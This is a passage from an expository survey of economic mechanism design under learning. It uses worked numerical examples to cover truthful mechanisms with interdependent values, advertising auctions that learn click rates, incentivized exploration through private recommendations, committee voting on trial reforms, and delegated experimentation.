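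Another limitation arises when people are free to walk away. Kunimoto and Zhang (2019) consider a buyer and a seller who each know something about a good's value. They note that a general version of Mezzetti's mechanism is truthful and efficient, with payments that always sum to zero. But in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (2020), they give an example in which it never guarantees that both sides want to trade. Mezzetti's 2007 sequel gives conditions under which a seller who knows nothing can use the two reports to collect the buyers' full gain from a sale.

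### Letting data replace the second report

Bergemann and colleagues replace the second report with evidence that the planner collects. The agents report their values and signals, the planner makes the efficient decision, and some data about the state then arrive. The planner uses the data and the reported values to work out how the decision turned out for everyone else. Agent *i* receives

$$h_i(\theta_{-i},s_{-i},\hat\omega)+\sum_{j\ne i}u_j\big(x^*(\theta,s),\hat\omega,\theta_j\big).$$

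Here θ stands for the reported values, *s* for the reported signals, *x*\* for the efficient decision, and ω̂ for the planner's estimate of the state. The term $h_i$ can be anything that doesn't depend on agent *i*'s own report.

Suppose the planner later learns that the right size for the warehouse was 10.4. With a size of 11, B's loss was 0.6² = 0.36, so the planner charges A that amount without asking B.

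The term $h_i$ can also reward A for her evidence. A natural choice compares B's loss with the loss he would have suffered if the planner had relied on his report alone. If the managers' errors are independent, A then pays 1 on average for pulling the size towards her bias, and receives the square of the distance by which her evidence moved the estimate. If it moved the estimate from 9 to 10, she receives 1 and breaks even. A manager earns money if she has good evidence and no bias, but ends up paying if she has a strong bias and little evidence.

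How good the data must be depends on how the agents' payoffs vary with the state:

| What the planner learns | What else must hold | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | Nothing further | Exact posterior equilibrium |
| An unbiased estimate, right on average | Each agent's payoff is linear in the state | Exact posterior equilibrium |
| An estimate that converges on the truth as data accumulate | Payoffs and beliefs vary smoothly | Approximate, with regret shrinking towards zero |

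In the last case, an honest agent might have done slightly better by lying, and the difference shrinks at about the same rate as the estimate's error.

The condition on linear payoffs matters because errors that average out in an estimate may not average out in a payoff. Suppose a company advertises a game for two players, so that an advert is worth something only if two visitors both click. The payoff is then proportional to the square of the click rate, which is 0.01 if the rate is 0.1. An estimate based on one visitor is either 0 or 1 and is right on average, but its square averages 0.1, ten times too high. An agent who could steer the planner towards this advert would, on average, get credit for ten times the benefit. With an estimate based on a thousand visitors, the square averages 0.01009, which is less than 1% too high.

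The planner can't build the estimate from the agents' original reports, even if together they would reveal the state, because agents could then change their payments by misreporting. The planner could instead ask the agents to gather new data after the decision and use only the others' data to set each agent's payment. But then no agent's data would affect her own payment, which is also the weakness of Mezzetti's second report. The method also fails if one agent's private value directly affects another's payoff, because her report then affects her own payment in ways other than through the decision.

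In all these mechanisms, the planner has to know how signals relate to the state to work out the efficient decision. Wüthrich and colleagues think this makes mechanisms like Mezzetti's less relevant in practice. A city can't model all the data that flood experts might have, so in their own mechanism the experts report only a probability.

### Advertisers who know the click rate

Online advertising is an example of this approach, because a website records the clicks. Suppose two advertisers compete for one space, and a click is worth 3 to the first and 2 to the second. Every advert in this space has the same chance of a click. Neither advertiser knows that chance exactly, but each has some evidence about it. The first advertiser should win, whatever the click rate.

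Suppose the website charges for each display, and the winner pays 2 times the average of the two reported click rates. If both report 5%, she pays 0.10 for a display that is worth 0.15 to her. If she instead reports 1%, the average falls to 3% and she pays 0.06. The loser also has no reason to be careful, since his report affects only what his rival pays.

If the website charges 2 for each actual click instead, neither reported rate affects anything. The winner makes a profit of 1 on every click, so she has no reason to misstate the rate. She can't lower the price by understating her value, because the price is the other advertiser's value. He could win only by claiming that a click is worth more than 3 to him, and he would then pay 3 for clicks worth 2. This ordinary form of pricing is an example of the second case in the table, because the clicks give an unbiased estimate of the rate and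 the payoffs are linear in the rate.

It breaks down if each advert has its own click rate. Suppose the first advertiser knows that her rate is 2%, and the second knows that his is 5%. A display is worth 0.06 to her and 0.10 to him, so he should win. But if she claims a rate of 10%, the website gives her the space and charges her 2 per click. She makes a profit of 1 per click, or 0.02 per display, whereas she would have earned nothing by reporting honestly. Exaggerating her rate doesn't increase what she pays, because she is charged only for the clicks that happen.

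The right charge is what her rival lost, 0.10 per display. That would be 5 for each of her real clicks, because his click rate is two and a half times hers. The website can't work this out from the results. As with other rejected options, it has no data on his click rate because it didn't show his advert.

The website could use data on the loser's adverts from other pages. Otherwise it can sometimes show the losing advert, just as a planner who wants honest forecasts for every option sometimes takes the worse one. Suppose it gives the space to the apparent winner 90% of the time and picks at random between the two the other 10%, so the loser's advert appears 5% of the time. If that advert has a 5% click rate and the apparent winner pays 40 for each click on it, her average charge is 0.05 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.10. The space is worth less than 0.06 to her, so she would no longer want to win by lying.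 Raising the 90% to 99% would waste fewer displays, but the charge per click would have to rise to 400 to keep the same average.

Bergemann and colleagues apply the same mechanism to text that a language model writes for a website. Advertisers want to influence the text, but they may also know things that would make it more useful to the reader. The website's model provides a default answer, and advertisers can pay to move the text away from it. Each advertiser's payment depends on how the change affects the other advertisers and on how far the text moves from the default. The website uses clicks and other responses to estimate what the reader wanted, so advertisers don't have to report how the text turned out for them.

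## Learning over repeated decisions

Many planners face the same question repeatedly, and each result improves later decisions. But testing mostly benefits people who come later, so agents have a reason to wait for somebody else to take the first copy, as they did at the start of this report.

### Recommending an untested option

Suppose people arrive one at a time and each chooses between two options, such as two routes to work. Option A is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Option B is worth 2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 0.4 on average. Each option is worth the same to everyone, so a single try reveals its value.

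The first person takes A, because its expected value is 0.5 and B's is 0.4. Suppose everyone sees the outcome. If A is worth 0, the second person tries B. If A is worth 1, everyone keeps taking A, as in a cascade, and nobody learns whether B is worth 2, although there is a one in five chance that it is.

Now suppose only the planner sees the results, and recommends an option to each person in private. The planner always recommends B to the second person if A failed, and recommends it with probability *x* if A succeeded. She knows this policy but not the result. When she hears "B", she puts the chance that A succeeded at *x*/(1 + *x*), which is also what she expects to get from A. She expects 0.4 from B whatever happened to A, so she follows the recommendation if

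$$\frac{x}{1+x}\le 0.4,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x\le\tfrac23.$$

The third person is easier to persuade. By then the planner has usually seen both results, so a recommendation of B may mean that the planner knows B is worth 2. Such cases add 0.27 to her payoff on average. She does worse by following the recommendation only if A succeeded and nobody has tried B yet. This happens with probability 1/6 and she then loses 0.6, an average loss of 0.1. The planner can therefore send her to B whenever B is still untested, and everyone after her gets the better option.

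| Person | Expected value if results are public | Expected value with private recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fourth and later | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The group as a whole is ahead from the sixth person on. The second person bears most of the loss that makes this possible. She does no worse than if she had known nothing about A's result, but she would have done better if the planner had told her.

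*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) solved the general problem for two options whose values are unknown but fixed. The expected loss from trying B is smallest when A has turned out badly, so the best policy has the second person test B after A's worst results, the third after somewhat better ones, and so on. Only a limited number of people ever have to test B, however many people there are. After the second person, the expected loss from the remaining testing equals the difference between the options' average values, which is 0.1 in the example. Each later person can bear at least as much of this loss as the third, who could bear 0.27. The total loss is therefore bounded, and the average loss per person shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of people.

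The method works only if A might disappoint. If A's worst possible value were 0.45, everyone would know that a recommendation of B could only be a test, and nobody would follow it.

Getting people to try B is easier if they don't know their place in line. Someone who knows only that she is second or third will follow a planner who always has the second person try B, because she may be the third person, who benefits from what the second learns. Kremer and colleagues point out that if each person thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, she wants whatever is best for the average person, so her interests no longer conflict with the planner's. They cite the navigation app Waze, whose president admitted that it sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route.

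The planner can replace some of the persuasion with payments. To have the second person always try B, the planner would have to pay her 0.6 whenever a public result showed that A had succeeded, or 0.3 on average. If the result is secret, paying her 0.1 is enough. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a planner with a budget should spend all of it on the second person. When results are noisy and the planner has to pay for many tests, the total payment needn't be large. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) describes earlier work in which both the payments and the losses from testing grow only with the logarithm of *T*.

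### Starting small

In the example, the second person trusted the planner because A might have failed. When there is a single new product that people would rather skip, they need another reason to trust the planner. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) considers products such as films, where the planner's own research can provide that reason.

Suppose a film has a 0.4 chance of being good. A good film is worth 1 to a viewer, a bad one is worth 0, and watching costs 0.5 in time, so nobody would watch it unprompted. The planner's research identifies a good film a quarter of the time and never mistakes a bad one for good. If the research finds nothing, the planner can still recommend the film to a third of the audience. Someone who hears a recommendation then puts the chance that the film is good at

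$$\frac{0.4\times0.25+\tfrac13\times0.4\times0.75}{0.4\times0.25+\tfrac13\times0.9}=0.5,$$

which is just enough for her to watch. If the planner did no research, nobody would believe the first recommendation and nobody would watch.

Che and Hörner call an unjustified recommendation "spam" and show that the planner should start with very little of it. Over time it becomes more likely that some viewer has found the film to be good, so recommendations become more credible and the planner can send more spam. If no good news arrives, the planner eventually stops recommending the film.

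Private recommendations work better than public ones. If everyone can see that the planner has recommended the film to only some people, they know the recommendation is spam. A planner who must recommend publicly has to start at a random time, so that people can't tell whether good news prompted the recommendation. This slows learning and leaves people worse off on average.

### What the learning costs

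Real results are noisy, so the planner needs many tries of each option. The usual measure of the cost is regret, the total amount by which people fall short of what they would have got if everyone had taken the best option from the start. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, give a policy that people are willing to follow and whose regret is at most

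$$c_P+c_0\min\!\left(\frac{m}{\Delta}\log T,\ \sqrt{mT\log T}\right).$$

Here *m* is the number of options, Δ is the gap between the average values of the best and second-best options, $c_0$ is a fixed constant, and $c_P$ depends only on the prior. Apart from $c_P$, this is about the best any planner could do by giving orders. For a million people and two options with values between 0 and 1, the square root is about 5,300 in total, or half a percent of the maximum value per person.

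The term $c_P$ is the loss from persuading the first people to try an option that looks worse. It can be arbitrarily large, and in some cases it grows exponentially with the number of options. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that this is unavoidable. In their model, testing one option may give no information about the others. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) instead studies options that are points in a ball, whose average values depend linearly on their coordinates. Each test gives some information about every option, and the number of initial tests grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

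Mansour and colleagues also show how to convert any learning algorithm into one whose recommendations people will follow. After a start-up period, the converted version learns like the original, but slower by a constant factor that depends on the prior.

With several options, the order of testing matters. Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, found the best policy when the most promising option has three possible values and the others have two. Under this policy, the planner finishes testing each option before starting on a less promising one. For each option, the planner randomly picks one person who may have to test it, so nobody can tell whether she was picked.

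People can also affect one another, as when an app sends every driver down the same quiet road. Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Exploration*, allow for this and find that there may be combinations of choices that no policy can persuade people to try. They compare the planner only with the best result possible using combinations people can be persuaded to try. The planner's shortfall from that benchmark, called regret, stays below a constant if values are fixed and grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds if they are noisy.

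### When people stop following

These schemes work only if the planner can commit to a policy. In the two-option example, a planner who cares about the whole group would like the second person to try B every time A has succeeded, not just two thirds of the time. If she expects the planner to recommend B every time, she learns nothing from the recommendation and takes A. Che and Hörner suggest that a platform can commit by limiting how many titles it recommends, because users will ignore its recommendations if it makes too many. The music service Pandora had a built-in limit, since its musicologists took about 20 minutes to classify each song.

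The planner must also know what people believe. Someone who thinks that B has only a 0.15 chance of being worth 2 will follow the recommendation only if *x* is at most 0.43, so she won't follow it if the planner sets *x* at 2/3. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes this requirement by relying on people's uncertainty about their place in line. Some algorithms ensure that, however the options' values change, the people who were recommended a given option would have gained almost nothing on average if they had all taken some other option instead. Someone who might be any of those people therefore has almost nothing to gain by ignoring the recommendation.

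People don't have to share a prior, and the planner doesn't need to know anyone's. A customer can know roughly where she is in line, but she must be unsure by about 500 places either way, whereas earlier guarantees covered someone certain of being the 113,495th customer. She must also think that every option has some chance of being the best and that values change slowly.

A leak is harder to deal with, because the planner's influence comes from knowing more than the people it advises. Drivers can learn earlier results from traffic reports, and diners can learn them from friends. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) suppose that each person has an even chance of privately seeing all the earlier results, and that the planner can't tell who has seen them. Someone who knows that A is worth 1 will refuse B, so a planner that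 makes only recommendations everyone will want to follow can never recommend B after a good result for A.

Chakarov and colleagues show that a planner can sometimes do better by dropping the requirement that people follow its recommendations. The planner instead chooses messages so that any reasonable response leads to enough testing. A response is reasonable if no other choice is at least as good in every case the person considers possible and better in some. In their example this succeeds where recommendations fail, but in other cases no message works. They also warn against relying on people to follow advice when they are indifferent, as the second person is when *x* is exactly 2/3. The planner can fix this by recommending B slightly less often. In some problems, though, any policy that gives people a strict reason to follow it tests too little to find the best option.

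Finally, the planner may not know what an option costs each person. Suppose the cost of watching the film is private and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The share of people who watch then equals the probability they give to the film being good. That probability averages 0.4 under any policy, so each extra viewer for an untested film means one fewer for a film known to be good. Che and Hörner report that in this case the best policy is to tell everyone the truth, without trying to persuade anyone to test.

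### Committees that stop a trial too soon

Some trials, such as a trade reform or a new way of organising a workplace, need a group's consent. Everyone takes part, each person gradually learns how the change affects her, and the group votes on whether to continue. Quality is no longer the same for everyone, because a reform can be good for some people and bad for others.

Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2010) showed that majorities tend to end trials of a reform too early. In the main model, the status quo pays everyone the same, while the reform pays winners more and losers nothing. At the start, nobody knows whether they are a winner or a loser. Winners find out at random times, and those who have not found out grow steadily more pessimistic about being winners.

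Members voting on a reform face two risks that someone deciding alone would not, because the results change who controls the vote. If enough people discover that they are winners, they will make the reform permanent, and the losers will be stuck with it. If too few do, the others will end the reform, and a member who has found that it suits her will lose it.

The three-member version that Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019) designed for a laboratory experiment in *Collective Experimentation* shows the size of the effect. Each member is equally likely to be a winner or a loser. The reform pays a winner 500 and a loser 50, while the status quo pays everyone 350. The trial has two rounds, and in each round a winner has a one-half chance of finding out that she is one. The committee votes after the first round on whether to continue, and after the second on whether to adopt the reform.

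Suppose the first round reveals one winner. Each of the other two members now has a one-third chance of being a winner. If the trial continues, one more success will give the reform a majority. An unsure member compares this with stopping:

| Second round | Probability | Gain or loss for her |
|---|---|---|
| She learns that she is a winner | 1/6 | +150 |
| Only the other unsure member does | 5/36 | −210 |
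| Neither does | 25/36 | 0 |

The first row is worth +25 to her and the second −29, so she votes to stop, as does the other unsure member. If she could decide alone, the second row would not apply and she would continue. Continuing would also be better for the group, which would gain 37.5 on average, because the known winner has so much to gain. If the first round had revealed no winners, the committee would have continued, since a single success in the second round could not then have produced a majority.

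Faster results don't solve this. Suppose a committee of five has two known winners, the reform gives winners 2 and losers 0, and the status quo gives everyone 1. The next success gives the winners a majority. It is equally likely to come to any of the three unsure members, so each has a one-third chance of getting 2 and a two-thirds chance of being stuck with a reform worth 2*p* to her, where *p* is her chance of being a winner. If *p* is below 0.25, her expected payoff is less than 1, and the three vote to stop even if the results would arrive at once. Strulovici shows that in very large groups, people vote as if they could learn nothing from a trial.

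### A quorum that rises over time

No fixed voting threshold corrects this in general. If the reform needs unanimous support, no voter has to fear that others will force it on her, but a voter who turns out to benefit is then very unlikely to keep it. Strulovici solves this with a quorum for continuing the reform that starts low and rises on a schedule agreed at the outset.

This works because the votes are predictable. Known winners always vote to continue. Unsure members ignore the winners' gains, so they always vote to stop when stopping is best for the group. The planner can therefore set the quorum at each date to the number of winners that would make the trial worth continuing. That number rises over time because unsure members become less likely to benefit the longer they go without good news, so it takes more winners to make up for them.

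The group has to commit to the schedule, because if members can reset the quorum at each vote, whoever has control will use it for their own benefit and the inefficiency returns. The result also depends on news being good. If the reform seems fine until it suddenly harms someone, an unsure majority may continue the trial for too long because it ignores the members already harmed.

Freer and colleagues tested the idea on 96 students. In their three-member version, the best rule is to skip the vote after the first round. Half of the students played under this rule, and the other half voted by majority every time. Everyone played 15 games, and the groups changed after each one. The theory predicts that a group will earn about 47 tokens more than the status quo under the best rule and 32 more under repeated majority voting. Groups actually earned 14.4 tokens less than the status quo under the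 best rule and 3.0 less under repeated voting.

The students were too optimistic. In the final vote, those with no good news still voted to adopt about a quarter of the time. When only one member was a known winner, groups under the "best" rule adopted the reform in 36% of games, though they should never have done so. Groups that also voted after the first round adopted it in 22%, because they had already stopped some of these trials. The extra vote also stopped some good reforms. Groups with at least two known winners adopted the reform 75% of the time with the extra vote and 94% without it.

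Over the last five games, repeated voting earned 7.9 tokens more than the status quo, and the "best" rule earned 0.8 fewer. Results under both rules were improving, so more practice might have changed the ranking. However, Freer and colleagues estimate that repeated voting stays ahead as long as people make mistakes 5–10% of the time. The experiment tested skipping a vote in a very short trial, not a gradually rising quorum, but it suggests that a planner should be wary of removing votes that let people correct their mistakes.

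### Letting a better-informed agent run the trial

A planner often hands a trial to an agent who knows more about the project, such as the head of a research team. The agent may also care more about success than the planner does, and so want to continue the trial longer.

Suppose a good project has a one-half chance of succeeding in each month until it does, and a bad one never succeeds. Each month costs both of them 1. Success is worth 5 to the planner and 12 to the agent. Another month is worthwhile for the planner if the chance that the project is good is above 0.4, and for the agent if it is above 1/6. Each month without success halves the odds. The agent privately knows the initial chance, which is equally likely to be any of three values:

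| Agent's initial belief | Months the planner would want | Months the agent would want | Months run under a three-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.89 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The planner can't pay the agent to report her belief honestly, but can limit how long she continues. If the planner based that limit on her reported belief, every agent would claim to be more optimistic than she is. The best single limit here is three months. The most pessimistic agent stops on her own after two months, and the others continue until the limit.

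The agent no longer has a reason to lie about her belief, because it doesn't affect the limit. The planner could ask for her belief and promise the number of months she would want given her answer, up to three. The pessimist would get as many months as she wants, and nobody else could get more by lying. The planner would like to give the most optimistic agent a fourth month, but the middle agent also wants four and would then claim to be the most optimistic.

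Guo's *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* shows that a rule of this kind is the planner's best choice when payments are impossible and the planner can commit to the rule. In that model a project can succeed repeatedly, so the limit is a cutoff in beliefs. The planner tracks the probability that an observer without the agent's private information would assign to the project being good, and ends the project when that probability falls to a set level. Each success raises the probability and extends the deadline. The agent can therefore gain time by succeeding but not by claiming to be confident.

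The errors follow the same pattern as in the table. Pessimistic agents have complete freedom and continue too long, while the most optimistic have to stop too soon. The planner also has no reason to break the rule later. In the example, after three months without success, a planner who knows only that the agent hasn't given up would expect to lose by allowing a fourth month.

*Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026) studies a decision-maker who assesses a privately informed agent as evidence arrives, while agents with weak cases gradually drop out. A deadline that the decision-maker hasn't committed to leaves her worse off than having no deadline.

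### Auctions that learn click rates

In auctions for advertising space, the planner can choose the tests but needs honest bids. The previous section's two advertisers value a click at 3 and 2. When nobody knows either advertiser's click rate, the website must learn the rates while it sells the space. If the true rates are 4% and 5%, a display is worth 0.12 to the first advertiser and 0.10 to the second, so the first should win.

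If the website knew the rates, it would charge the first advertiser what her rival lost, or 2.50 per click. When it has to estimate them, her bid can also affect what it learns. Suppose the website mostly shows whichever advert currently looks more valuable, and the second advert gets no clicks in its first few displays. The first advertiser's price then falls to nearly zero and stays there until the website tries the second advert again. By overstating her value, she can make the second advert look less worth trying and so keep her price low.

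Moshe Babaioff, Yogeshwer Sharma and Aleksandrs Slivkins studied which of these auctions keep advertisers honest whatever pattern of clicks occurs. They showed that, if the website doesn't randomise, the displays it learns from can't depend on the bids. The simplest such auction shows each advert a set number of times for free, estimates the click rates, and then sells all the remaining displays at once. An honest bid is then best for each advertiser, even if the estimates are wrong. The first advertiser wins if her bid times her estimated rate is higher than the second's, which happens exactly when the price per click is below her bid.

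The drawback is that the website has to decide how much to test before it has seen any results. With a million displays and 1,000 tests of each advert, the wrong advert wins about 19% of the time, and the expected loss is about 3,900 in advertisers' value. With 10,000 tests of each, the expected loss is about 260. If the two adverts were closer in value, the website would need far more tests to tell them apart. A website that could adjust as it went would stop testing an advert once it was clearly worse.

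To see how this affects regret, suppose the website tests each of *m* adverts *N* times. The tests cost up to about *mN*, and the estimates are then off by about 1/√*N*, which costs about *T*/√*N* over the remaining displays. The total is smallest when the two costs are about equal, and comes to roughly

$$m^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis cite a proof by Babaioff and colleagues that no schedule chosen in advance can do better than this in the worst case. An algorithm that adapts as it learns can achieve regret close to √(*mT*). With two adverts and a million displays, ignoring constants, that is about 1,400, compared with 12,600 for the truthful auction.

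Randomising removes most of this gap. In later work, Babaioff, Robert Kleinberg and Slivkins let the website adapt as it learns, but occasionally lower an advertiser's bid at random. She normally pays her full bid for each click, and gets a large refund when the website lowers her bid. The refunds are just large enough to make honest bidding best on average over the website's random draws, but an advertiser's bill can vary a good deal.
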